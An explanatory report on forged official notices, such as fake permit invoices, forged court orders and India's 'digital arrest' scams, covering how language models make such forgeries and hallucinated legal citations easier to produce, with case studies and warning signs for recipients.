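# Fabricated regulations and official notices: how language models help fraudsters impersonate employers and institutions, and how to stop it

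## What a fabricated notice is and how the fraud runs

A fabricated notice is a message or document in which the sender impersonates an employer or institution, such as a personnel department, court, city or police force. The sender tells the recipient to do something, such as pay a fee, sign in to an account or stop an activity, and often cites a policy or case number that does not exist. People forged such notices long before AI, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have made it easy to produce official-sounding text in quantity.

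On 2 December 2026, SuperTalk Mississippi reported in *Mississippi DPS warns of AI-generated fake public safety advisory* (2026) that the state had warned about a post that looked like a safety advisory from Governor Tate Reeves. The post claimed that from 1 January 2027 Mississippi would restrict bonfires, rides on horses or all-terrain vehicles, and other big outdoor gatherings, but no such rules existed. The document carried state seals, agency identifiers, a false signature and a QR code, according to Bureau of AI's *Fake AI-generated advisory impersonating Mississippi Gov. Tate Reeves spread on social media* (2026), an entry in a register of AI incidents. The state's Department of Public Safety asked people not to share the post or scan the code.

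As of early December, nobody had established a loss or a motive, or reported who made the document or which AI tool they used. The department's word is the only evidence that AI was used at all. The notice is certainly fabricated, but it may not be part of a fraud. The QR code is the main reason to suspect one, because a code hides its destination until someone scans it. *Panola County sheriff's office warns of fake toll notice*, from Desoto County News, describes what happened when the office's staff followed the code on a fake toll notice in Mississippi, which has no toll roads. They landed first on a site whose name suggested a clothes shop, then on another unrelated site. The register doesn't list a destination for the code on the governor's advisory, which could have led to a payment page, a joke or nothing.

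### The terms

Most fraud of this sort is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain money, passwords or access. The definitions that NIST, the US standards institute, has collected mostly concern the theft of sensitive information, but the FBI also uses the word for emails that only ask for a payment. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person or organisation.

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a manager, colleague or supplier, or takes over that person's account, to divert a payment. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers the year's complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), describes both variants in house purchases. In March 2025, an elderly buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for more than $1.3 million from the "title company", the firm that handles the transfer of ownership. The FBI calls that email "compromised",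 which suggests a hijacked account. In August, other buyers wired more than $449,000 after someone impersonated their attorneys by email.

The lure of a phishing message is its cover story, such as a changed leave policy or an unpaid permit fee. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI-written phishing, divides a typical message into a pretext (the invented situation or identity), an inducement (the action the sender wants), persuasive cues such as a time limit, and a means of taking that action, usually a link. In a fabricated notice, the pretext is official, and fabricated identifiers often support it. These are invented regulation, form, case or policy numbers in the format of real ones. Such details need not be convincing, and a fake arrest warrant that circulated in Harrison County, Mississippi, in August 2026 had the wrong statutes and a date in 2027, according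 to WXXV News 25's *Harrison County Sheriff's Office warns residents of arrest warrant scam* (2026).

### One notice, stage by stage

In September 2025 the contractor Rochon Corporation, which had bid to install a digital sign at a Minneapolis middle school, received an email from someone using the name of Ben Carrier, a real city planner. The sender wrote that the company's sign variance, a permission to depart from the zoning rules, had been recommended for approval, and that Rochon could avoid administrative delays before the final authorisation by paying the attached invoice for $4,800. Planning Magazine's *Fraud Alert* describes the case, and many other cities have reported nearly identical ones.

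The fraud begins with the choice of a target, which criminals can find in a city's public records. Planning departments publish agendas and case files so that neighbours can follow proposed building projects. The FBI's alert *Criminals Impersonating City and County Officials in Phishing Emails* (9 March 2026) explains that criminals use this public permit information both to find victims and to sound legitimate. A fraudster can learn a name, an address and a project from an open application, and also that the applicant expects to owe the city money. Some cities published contact details as well. Nevada City, California, stopped printing applicants' email addresses and phone numbers in its agenda packets after fake invoices reached several of them in June 2025, the local news site YubaNet reported. Public records may not explain every case. Police in Miami have looked into whether someone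 also breached the city's databases or email accounts.

First contact usually comes by email. Planning Magazine found that many of these messages arrive within hours or days of a public meeting or a posting on the city's website. They appear to come from the planning department, which the applicant is already waiting to hear from. The address typically has a username resembling the department's name, at a domain that does not belong to any government.

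Next, the fraudsters make the notice look official. The email to Rochon had a real official's name and the correct details of the project. Meg McMahan, the city's planning director, said that "the amount of detail that they had was alarming". Elsewhere, fraudsters have added seals, references to municipal and state statutes, and copied signatures. Nearly everything in such a notice can be true except the sender and the debt, so an applicant can check the case number, the address and the planner's name and find that they all match.

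The threat to Rochon was only a hint of delay, but other fraudsters press harder. In Gray, Maine, a property owner told the zoning board about an email on town letterhead, with the planning director's forged signature, that demanded a wire transfer before the next evening's meeting. The town's code enforcement officer said that AI had generated it, according to The Maine Wire's *Maine Town Hit with Sophisticated AI Generated Phishing Scam* (2025). The fraudster didn't need to invent a deadline, since the hearing was real and the owner already knew about it. In Greeley, Colorado, the messages threatened fines, as The NoCo Herald's *Greeley warns permit applicants of fake invoices and fine threats* (2026) reported in November, eight months after the FBI's alert.

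The sender asked Rochon for a wire transfer, with payment instructions to follow in a separate email. The message also required all correspondence on the case to go by email, for "accountability, transparency, and ease of auditing". The fraudster invented this rule and gave it a reason that sounds like good government. The FBI found the same kind of rule in other fake invoices and says it is meant to deter the victim from telephoning the city. Calling a number from the city's own website would quickly expose the fraud. Such a call is a separate-channel check, in which the recipient confirms a request through contact details found independently of the message.

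Rochon did not pay, because its staff noticed the address and knew that the city takes card payments in person or by phone and does not ask for wires of that size. The City of Minneapolis' *Phishing campaign about permits hits Minneapolis* (2026) reports at least 15 such emails over the previous year and no known victim in the city, though officials suspected that others had gone unreported.

Applicants in other places did lose money. One in Baltimore sent $3,800 and then received a demand for $2,800 more. He also missed his real hearing because the fraudster had told him that the city had approved his project, and the planning staff learned of the fraud only when they asked him why he hadn't come, according to WMAR's *Scammers target permit applicants, pose as officials, and steal thousands*. A business in Oskaloosa, Iowa, paid a fake invoice for a rezoning application and discovered the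 fraud when it called the city about a confusing second bill. First-time applicants are probably the easiest to deceive because they don't know what the normal fee is.

Fraudsters can move the money on quickly, and through other victims' accounts. In the Missouri house purchase, the account meant to receive the $1.3 million belonged to the victim of a different scam, whom fraudsters had told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. Its bank recalled the wire because the FBI had already flagged the account. If a notice asks the recipient to sign in or open a document instead of paying, the recipient loses a password or control of a computer, and the theft of money may come later or not at all.

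### The same fraud before AI

None of these stages needs a language model. In April 2008 as many as 2,000 senior managers at large American companies received emailed subpoenas that appeared to come from the federal court in San Diego, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Hoax Subpoena EMails Shine Light on Spearphishing* (2008). Each message had the executive's name, company and phone number and an order to appear before a grand jury. To read the supposed full subpoena, the executive had to follow a link and install a plug-in that recorded keystrokes and sent passwords to the criminals, as the Washington State Attorney General's Office's *Phishing attack targets CEOs fake subpoena* explained at the time. The Justice Department said hoaxers had recently misused the names of other government bodies, including the FBI. Governor Reeves had also been impersonated before. In September 2020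 a letter on Facebook, with his portrait, the state seal and a forged signature, claimed to end Mississippi's mask mandate. The letter was poorly written and ordered businesses to take down signs about masks "on or in they establishments", according to the text reprinted in Jackson Free Press' *Mississippi* (2020).

The seal, the signature, the invented order and even the personal details are old. A language model adds fluent text fitted to each recipient, at almost no cost per message. The senders of 2008 could drop a name and a phone number into a template. The email to two homeowners in Nevada City summarised their own project, including the pest-damaged siding, the fire-rated shingles and their insurer's demands, and praised them for a responsible approach to safety. One newsroom, YubaNet, judged from the style that the email and the invoice were AI-written, but a patient human with the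 agenda packet could have written the same thing. Miami saw about a dozen clumsy emails early in 2025 and, within a year, more polished ones with the names and signatures of real officials. Planning Magazine reports that many planners suspect AI but cannot prove it.

### Forgery, hallucination and the mistaken chatbot

A rule that does not exist can also reach people without any fraudster, and it helps to keep the cases apart.

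A forgery is a deliberate fraud in which someone chooses an institution to impersonate and writes the notice, or has a model write it. The email-only rule in Minneapolis is a forgery in this sense whether or not software drafted it. The Mississippi advisory is also a forgery, since somebody put the governor's name on it, but the motive is unknown and it may turn out to be a prank. Pranks can look just as official. *A Scammer Forged a Letter from Alabama's Governor*, by Collins, describes a letter that claimed to ban cellular trail cameras, which hunters use to watch for game, and set out penalties for first, second and third violations.

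A hallucination is false content that a language model states as fact without being asked to invent it. Suppose an office manager asks a chatbot to summarise the local rules on shop signs, and the answer includes a permit fee and a section number that the city never adopted. The manager believes the answer and forwards it to the staff, who receive a false rule that looks official even though nobody intended to deceive them.

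Hallucinations can also end up inside forgeries. YubaNet suspected some in the Nevada City notice, whose invoice listed eight charges, from $2,000 for processing the application to $900 for "Record-Keeping & Compliance Audits", and totaled $5,953. One of the homeowners learned from the planning department that two other applicants had received bills for the same amount, which suggests a stock invoice rather than a calculation for each project. Outsiders can't tell whether the fraudster or a model invented the compliance audits.

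An institution's own chatbot can also give wrong information about its policy. An assistant on a city's website might list a fee that is not due, or a company's personnel chatbot might describe leave that the contract does not grant. Because the website and the institution are genuine, the usual signs of forgery are missing and checking the sender does not help. Applicants and employees have to compare the answer with the published rule or contract, or ask a member of staff.

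The hallucinated sign rule and the chatbot's mistake show why invented rules are now so easy to produce, though neither is fraud. A model can generate a plausible fee schedule without any intent to deceive and without information about the real one, and a criminal who uses the model doesn't need to know the real one either.

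## How language models produce plausible rules, reference numbers and forms

A language model learns from an enormous number of documents to predict which word, or fragment of a word, is likely to come next. To write an answer, it picks a likely fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the step. City codes, court filings and permit letters follow very regular patterns, so a model learns the format of a legal citation about as well as it learns spelling.

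If someone asks a chatbot for the rule on shop signs in Larkmere, a town that does not exist, it could cite "Larkmere Municipal Code § 17.48.060(C) (Ord. 2019-14)", a reference in which every part follows a real convention.

| Part | Convention behind it | What only the town's records could confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Larkmere Municipal Code | American towns often give their collected laws this kind of name | The town has such a code |
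| 17 | Many codes put zoning in Title 17 | Title 17 is about zoning here too |
| 48 | Chapters often have two-digit numbers | Chapter 48 exists and covers signs |
| 060 | Section numbers often rise in tens, to leave room for additions | The chapter has a section 060 |
| (C) | Long sections have lettered paragraphs | The section has a third paragraph |
| Ord. 2019-14 | Many councils number ordinances by year | The council passed this ordinance, and it dealt with signs |

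The model generates these pieces from left to right, fitting each to the ones before it, without consulting the town's code. It produces correct citations the same way. If a section appears thousands of times in the training data, the most likely continuation is usually also the true one. If it appears once or never, the model still gets the format right but guesses the numbers. The model can check a citation against a register only if it has a lookup tool, which lets it query a database and read the result before answering.

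*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate on the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones. Patterns help a model sort correct spellings from incorrect ones, but there are none to help it with birthdays or the choice between section 060 and section 070. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, a model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

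That bound applies to a model after its first training, before developers train it to answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that the later training often fails to fix the problem because most tests of AI systems give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model tuned for such tests scores higher by guessing.

### How often models invent citations

The error rate depends heavily on the model and the law. Alrajeh (2026), in *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?*, asked three freely available models which article of a data protection law governs a given matter. For the EU's GDPR, which appears often in web text, the models named the right article 94 to 100% of the time. For Saudi Arabia's more recent law, 60 to 77% of the answers gave a wrong article, with little difference between questions in Arabic and English.

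The wrong answers were hard to spot. On Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% of the wrong citations fell within three articles of the correct one, and most were to real articles on other subjects. The models gave 91% of all fabrications a confidence rating of at least 0.8 out of 1. The test was small, with 372 scored answers.

The strongest current models do far better. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 questions from Thai court decisions and checked the sections they cited against the statute book. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited, and Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model that anyone can download, invented 53% of the sections it cited. About four in five of the invented citations named a law that does not exist, and the rest cited nonexistent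 sections of real laws.

So developers can largely eliminate invented citations, at least in this kind of test. That helps the office manager who uses a good model, but it does little to stop a fraudster, who can choose any model and doesn't need the citation to be right.

Progress has also been uneven. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. The share of false case citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These rates aren't directly comparable with the ones above because they cover American case law rather than Thai statutes.

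Much higher figures for older systems still circulate. For example, *Commit or Abstain?*, a 2026 paper on missing legal authority, repeats that general-purpose models hallucinated on at least 58% of legal queries and commercial research tools on 17 to 33%. The commercial tools' range comes from *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study of tools that have changed since.

In court, an opponent or a judge has a reason to check citations. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, collects the resulting decisions in a database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. The quarterly count fell from 462 in the first quarter of the year to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin credits better models for most of the decline and doesn't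 think there are many cases, all things considered.

Most of these cases involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The database mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, so it omits fabrications that nobody caught and can't show what share of all filings contain false citations.

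Scientific papers have the same problem. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 references to works that do not exist.

### What search tools fix

A lookup tool almost eliminates invented citations if the model uses it. In the Thai test, all 13 proprietary models had rates of invented citations at or near zero once they could search the law. Several smaller models never or rarely used the same tool and still invented between 2 and 24% of the sections they cited.

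AI answers on search pages can also contain invented citations. In a case reported in November 2026, a senior prosecutor in England cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's report, which said the newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response during an internet search.

Other errors can remain even when a search succeeds, and they are harder to notice because the citation is real. The cited section may not support the claim, or the legislature may have amended it since. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested commercial research tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance law in the American states. Westlaw's tool was right 58% of the time and Lexis+ AI 64%. In one answer, Westlaw's tool wrongly attributed a legal power to Alaska and cited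 unrelated sections. Those scores are probably a little low because the official answer key had gaps and the Stanford team focused its corrections on its own competing tool.

Lawyers make research mistakes too. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared four AI products with a group of lawyers on 200 American legal research questions. All four products outperformed the lawyers, but *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that the market leaders were absent.

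Questions that assume a false rule are particularly risky. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight systems that retrieve legal text before answering. Between 8 and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support, depending on the system and the body of law. In a further set of questions written by people, those with a false premise produced high error rates. The models were older ones, the newest being GPT-5.

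Someone who pastes a suspicious notice into a chatbot might ask, "How do I pay the fee under section 17.48.060?" The question assumes that the section exists, and the chatbot may answer as if it does. In Alrajeh's test, which used no search tool, the models accepted a wrong article number suggested by the question in 19% of 52 answers.

### Chatbots that invented company policy

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Its answer linked to a page on the same website where the airline ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought tickets between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused to pay.

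British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, decided the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in February 2024. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot was accurate, and caused the customer a loss when he reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission".

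Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. The airline was liable even though another page had the correct information, because customers have no reason to check one part of a company's website against another. Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

Air Canada's chatbot may have been an older, scripted kind, although people often cite the case as an AI hallucination. The airline told the tribunal nothing about how the chatbot worked, and the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT came out. The decision is better evidence about who is responsible for a false policy than about how the policy arose, and it does not bind other courts.

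In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, found that it logged them out when they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that a subscription covered only one device, as a security feature. Others read about it on Reddit, and some announced that they were cancelling. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then wrote that no such policy existed and that the answer had come from an AI support bot. The company refunded the user and began to label AI replies to support emails.

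Many software licences limit the number of devices, so the invented rule was a likely continuation, as "Title 17" was. It also explained a fault that customers could see. Fraudsters look for the same combination of a plausible rule and a visible fault in a lure, but here a support bot produced it by accident and sent it from the company's real address.

### What a model adds to a forgery, and what it can't add

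Supporting paperwork may be the most useful thing a language model can produce for a deliberate forger. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, a model produced such paperwork even though no one had planned a forgery. Two lawyers filed a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and their opponents questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted purported copies of the opinions. ChatGPT had generated those as well, and they contained further false citations, according to Charlotin's entry. The judge found bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

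A forger can use the same ability to produce a letter, a matching invoice and a matching fee schedule, so a recipient who compares them will find that they agree. Forgers could do this before language models, but they had to write every page and keep the names, dates and amounts consistent themselves.

Models also write in an official tone in the recipient's language, using the stock phrases of a tax office or court. The legal details may be much less reliable than the wording. Alrajeh's results suggest that a notice in fluent Arabic could easily cite the wrong article of Saudi law, though few recipients would notice, because the article number would fall within the normal range.

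Models can also produce variants of a message with almost no effort. Chen and colleagues describe experiments in which models reworded a message to evade filters without changing its purpose. Defences that look for known wording will therefore catch less, and advice to watch for bad grammar will be less useful.

Generating text does not give a forger control of a real institution's domain, the part of an email address after the @ sign. The forger must separately register a similar domain or break into a genuine account, as happens in some business email compromise. Chen and colleagues' survey of AI-written phishing leaves out domain registration and message delivery. A model also can't add a case to a court's docket or a debt to a city's accounts by writing a convincing number. Even if a fraudster copies a real case number, the institution has no record of the false debt.

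The forger also has to find the payment route elsewhere. A model can write payment instructions, but they must send the money to an account the fraudster controls rather than the city's real one.

### Why recipients believe official notices

The classic research on authority predates language models by decades, and much of it used orders given in person or by telephone. None of the experiments below tested AI-written text. Newer studies measure click rates for AI-written phishing, but researchers can't tell from a click alone whether the seal, the deadline or the section number persuaded the recipient.

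In Stanley Milgram's first published obedience experiment (1963), a researcher told 40 men to give another man what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. Twenty-six went to the maximum. In a later version, when the researcher gave the orders by telephone, only about a fifth did. Distance greatly weakened the researcher's authority, and an email is more distant still. But complying with a notice is much easier, and often means paying a fee that the recipient half expects to owe.

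People may comply with a small request just because the person asking looks official. In an experiment by Leonard Bickman (1974), men gave passers-by minor orders, such as picking up a paper bag, and people obeyed them more often when they wore a guard's uniform than when they wore ordinary clothes. A letterhead and a form number may have the same effect, though Bickman did not test documents.

An invented rule also gives the recipient a reason to comply, and the reason need not be good. Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz (1978) had people ask to go first at a photocopier. When they had five pages to copy, 60% of those asked agreed to a bare request, and 93% agreed when the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. The empty reason made no difference when they had twenty pages. The email-only rule in Minneapolis, which was justified by transparency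 and auditing, was a small request, so a weak reason might have been enough. The request for $4,800 was larger and probably needed the help of a true case number and a real planner's name.

Brad Bell and Elizabeth Loftus (1989) found that trivial details in a witness's testimony could sway mock jurors, even when the details had no bearing on guilt. An exact section number or an invoice for $5,953 may sway people in the same way, since they tend to assume that someone who gives an exact figure has a source for it.

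Fake notices also threaten fines, delay or arrest. Kim Witte and Mike Allen (2000) combined many studies of health campaigns and found that frightening messages changed behaviour most when they also offered a remedy that people thought would work and felt able to carry out. Fake notices follow this pattern when they put a payment link under the threat. The comparison is loose, however, because health campaigns are honest and public.

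A fraudster who tells an employee to keep a payment secret, or an applicant to use only email, keeps them from asking anyone else about the request. In a hospital experiment by Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966), an unknown "doctor" telephoned 22 nurses and ordered twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. Twenty-one set out to give it before an observer stopped them. Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) repeated the test with a drug the nurses knew and let them talk to colleagues, and only 2 of 18 were ready to comply. Because the drug's familiarity and the chance to talk both changed, the experiment can't show how much the conversations mattered.

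## Recognising forged notices from public bodies

The recipient of a forged court order usually can't tell whether AI wrote it, and often the police can't either. If the forger used an AI company's service, the company can tell by examining the conversations, but few published cases have evidence that strong. More often, a city official or a journalist infers from a notice's style that AI wrote it, and in many cases nobody has mentioned AI.

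### What OpenAI saw

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the fullest account, of an operation OpenAI called "False Witness". The report describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, very likely based in Cambodia, that supported a recovery scam. In a recovery scam, fraudsters offer to help people who have already lost money to scammers get it back for a fee.

The scammers used ChatGPT to write material for at least six fake law firms and promoted the supposed recovery service through social media and online ads. They also impersonated real attorneys and American law enforcement. One of their websites posed as IC3, the FBI's complaint centre. Its "file a complaint" button led to a Telegram account, so a victim trying to report the original fraud would have reached the recovery scammers instead.

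In messages drafted with ChatGPT, the scammers claimed that the International Criminal Court supervised their work. That court tries people for genocide, war crimes and similar offences and does not supervise the recovery of stolen savings. The scammers promised to charge nothing until the victim had all the money back, but then asked for a 15% "service fee" before releasing the supposedly recovered funds, as well as deposits to activate an account and "consultation fees". They wanted payment in cryptocurrency, with a screenshot as proof.

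ChatGPT also produced supporting paperwork, including fake attorney registration records and a membership card for the New York State Bar Association. Even a genuine card would be weak evidence that someone is licensed to practise, because membership is voluntary and the state's courts license lawyers. Some accounts generated fake confidentiality agreements to discourage victims from seeking outside help. These may have been the most useful forgeries, because a real lawyer could have exposed the fraud in one call.

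However, the scammers' most common request to ChatGPT was to translate their chats with targets, sometimes into "American English" or the style of a lawyer, rather than to forge documents. OpenAI recognised the firms as fake from signs that did not depend on how well the scammers wrote. It found no evidence that the firms had licences, their street addresses did not appear to exist, and the same "attorney" sometimes worked for several of them.

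OpenAI's account links to an FBI alert about fictitious law firms. The FBI warns of references to regulators that do not exist, such as an "International Financial Trading Commission", and of lawyers who already know the exact amounts and dates of the victim's earlier transfers. A stranger who has these details may well have got them from the original scammers. In an earlier alert, the FBI put reported losses to such firms at more than $9.9 million between February 2023 and February 2024.

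Nobody knows how much of that money went to False Witness. The scammers' own messages suggest that individual victims lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this.

On 31 July 2026 OpenAI reported on a second Cambodian network, which it began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) places the network in or around Poipet, a city on the Thai border. The network ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and some of its members posed as police and told targets to pay fines for serious crimes. They used ChatGPT to generate images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI doesn't name the police forces or reproduce the images, so outsiders can't judge how convincing the notices were.

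The evidence on losses again comes from the scammers, whose messages suggest that they may have dealt with hundreds of targets across all the schemes and that some victims lost thousands of dollars. OpenAI could not confirm either claim. The people typing may also have been victims. Users kept records of workers' debts and disciplinary fines, and some conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts.

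The recipient of a forged notice can be a company, and the sender may want to silence someone rather than take money. OpenAI's February report covers a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to polish reports on campaigns against dissidents. The user quoted an official as saying that operators had forged papers from an American county court and shown them to a social media platform, hoping to get something taken down. The official said the attempt had not been completed but showed potential. OpenAI saw only this description of the forgery, and whether AI made the papers is unknown.

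### Permit fees, where officials suspect AI

The FBI's alert of 9 March 2026 on fake permit fees describes emails that used real application numbers and property addresses to support false invoices. The emails were written in professional language and referred to the relevant ordinances and the planning commission's procedures. The alert does not mention AI.

As with the Mississippi advisory, the suggestion that AI is involved comes from officials and journalists who have seen the messages, such as the code enforcement officer in Maine and the newsroom in California.

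The security firm Varonis found that phishing attacks rose by roughly 700% throughout 2025, while phishing attempts that used generative AI rose by 200%. If the two counts are comparable, phishing that used AI grew more slowly than phishing as a whole. These figures give little support to what Joseph Avanzato of Varonis told Planning Magazine, that it was "no coincidence" that phishing had grown along with the use of generative AI.

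Avanzato also pointed out that scammers can run a model on their own computers and train it on thousands of invoices and local building codes. No AI company would see their conversations with that model, so the lack of a provider's report on the permit fraud is weak evidence about whether the scammers used AI.

### Arrest, jury duty and expiring licences

Many forged notices accompany a phone call. The FBI's *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), an alert of 17 September, says scammers posing as officials mainly phone their victims but also use texts and emails. The FBI received nearly 61,000 complaints about such impersonation between January 2025 and July 2026, with losses of more than $1.6 billion.

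In most of these complaints, the caller accused the victim of a crime, or of a connection to one, and threatened arrest. The caller said the victim could pay to have the charges dropped, or help catch the "real" criminals. The alert has separate figures for several other pretexts, but not for this one.

| Pretext | Complaints | Reported losses | Average loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed jury duty or a missed court date | 6,833 | Nearly $36 million | About $5,300 |
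| Expiring passport, driving licence or professional licence | 496 | More than $348,000 | About $700 |
| A medical practitioner's licence that is expiring or was used in a crime | 3,322 | More than $37 million | About $11,000 |
| Threats from supposed foreign police or diplomats to extradite someone or cancel a passport | 1,809 | More than $140 million | About $77,000 |

Together these pretexts account for about $213 million. The remaining $1.4 billion or so was presumably lost mostly to threats of arrest. Individual losses vary widely around the averages, and a few very large ones could explain much of the last row. Still, it makes sense that victims lose so much to threats from abroad. The FBI notes that victims find these threats hard to verify because the supposed officials are overseas. A fraudster who cites an expiring licence can believably demand only a renewal fee.

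The alert mentions AI only in general terms, as a technology that lets scammers appear as officials on video calls. It doesn't say how many complaints involved AI or whether anyone used it to forge documents.

Canadian Lawyer's *Scammers impersonate judges in India scheme*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting, says that imitation FBI, Canadian, British and Australian police offices have been found in Cambodian scam centres. Jason Tower, an expert on organised crime, called the centres "basically like a global supermarket of fake police stations". According to the Journal, the scheme has not spread widely in Western countries because the gangs lack people who can do the accents. If that is the main obstacle, voice-changing software may help the gangs more than tools for writing fake court orders.

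### Forged court orders in India

In India such frauds are known as "digital arrests". Callers posing as investigators tell someone they are under arrest, produce fake paperwork, keep them on a phone or video call, often for days, and demand money. India's central bank has told the public that "there is no such thing as a 'digital arrest'", according to The Leaflet's *Can India's legal system combat the rising threat of digital arrest scams?*

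Between 3 and 16 September 2025 an elderly couple from the state of Haryana lost 10.55 million rupees, about $120,000, in this way. They complained to India's Supreme Court, which opened a case on its own initiative because the fraudsters had forged its orders. The Supreme Court of India's *In Re* (2025), issued that October, lists what the couple were shown during the calls or sent on WhatsApp:

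- a "freeze order" with the reference number "F.No. EC/IRA/BZO-I/02/2025", supposedly issued under the Prevention of Money Laundering Act, which is a real law
- an "arrest order" with the stamp of an officer of the Enforcement Directorate, the agency that investigates money laundering, and another stamp from a court
- a "surveillance order" with forged judges' signatures

The fraudsters also described fictitious proceedings before the Bombay High Court. One forged order used the name of a real Supreme Court judge, Sanjiv Khanna, according to the fact-checking site BOOM. Khanna had retired as chief justice in May, four months before the calls, so a search for his name might have raised doubts. But the couple had little chance to search. The callers seemed to know when the husband went out to buy milk, and they threatened the couple's granddaughter. The ordeal ended only after the fraudsters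 messaged the couple's daughter. The couple believe the fraudsters had by then taken all the money they could get.

Another victim, in Delhi, had a similar experience that March. According to the prosecution in a Delhi High Court case, a "surveillance officer" called her on WhatsApp, said that a court had ordered surveillance of her bank accounts, and added a supposed officer of the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI) to the call. The fraudsters then sent her a Supreme Court order.

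Some Indian forgeries are less careful. In April 2026 someone using the name Cyber Crime India sent *Cyber Crime Compliance Notice* (2026) to a public mailing list for developers of the Linux operating system. The message has a police letterhead and a long reference number, but the sender calls it an "official court order", which a police unit cannot issue. The sender also accuses the reader under the Indian Penal Code, which India replaced in July 2024, and misspells "offences" with an apostrophe. Nobody has said whether AI was involved, and these mistakes would be unusual for a current model.

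In June 2026, Sharma's *CBI Launches Nationwide Crackdown On Digital Arrest Scam Network* reported that the CBI had found a website with an address very similar to the Supreme Court's, where fraudsters had uploaded fake orders from courts and law enforcement agencies. The CBI linked the scam network to more than 200 cases, searched more than 80 locations and arrested two people on suspicion of setting up shell companies and bank accounts to launder the money. A victim who followed the fraudsters' link to check an order would have found it on what looked like the court's own site, which would have made the fraud more convincing.

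The Supreme Court had put the CBI in charge of a nationwide investigation in December 2025, after hearing that victims had lost nearly 30 billion rupees (about $335 million), according to *Apex Court Hands CBI Nationwide Probe of $335 Million Digital Arrest Scams* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. In September 2026, Mehta's *Digital Arrest Scams* reported searches at 89 locations and three more arrests. By late October the court was proposing to make banks compensate victims, according to Jain's *What Kind Of People Believe They Can Get Arrested On Mobile?* (2026). The title is a question from the chief justice, Surya Kant. The couple from Haryana are part of the answer, since they believed it when shown what looked like orders from his own court.

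Neither the Supreme Court's list of forgeries nor the CBI's account of the copied website mentions AI. A forger could make a fake court order with only a template, a scanned stamp and a judge's name from the news.

### Signs that survive good writing

The most durable warning signs in a forged notice come from two things the fraud needs to work. The money has to reach an account the fraudster controls, and the victim must not check with the real institution first. A fraudster can easily improve the notice's wording, but it is much harder to remove the parts that serve those needs.

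| Feature of the notice | Where it appeared | What it is worth when the prose is faultless |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar mistakes | The "court order" on the Linux mailing list | Nothing, because there are none to find |
| Seals, stamps and signatures | India, permit invoices | Nothing, because anyone can copy them |
| True names, addresses and case numbers | Permit invoices | Very little, because many are public |
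| Unfamiliar sender address | Permit invoices | Useful if the recipient knows the genuine address |
| Deadline or threat | Nearly every case | Weak, because real courts and planning boards set deadlines too |
| Unusual way to pay | False Witness, permit invoices, US police impersonation | Strong |
| Secrecy, or a ban on phoning | False Witness, permit invoices, US police impersonation | Strong |
| A body, power or procedure that does not exist | "Digital arrest", the invented trading commission | Strong, if the recipient looks it up independently |

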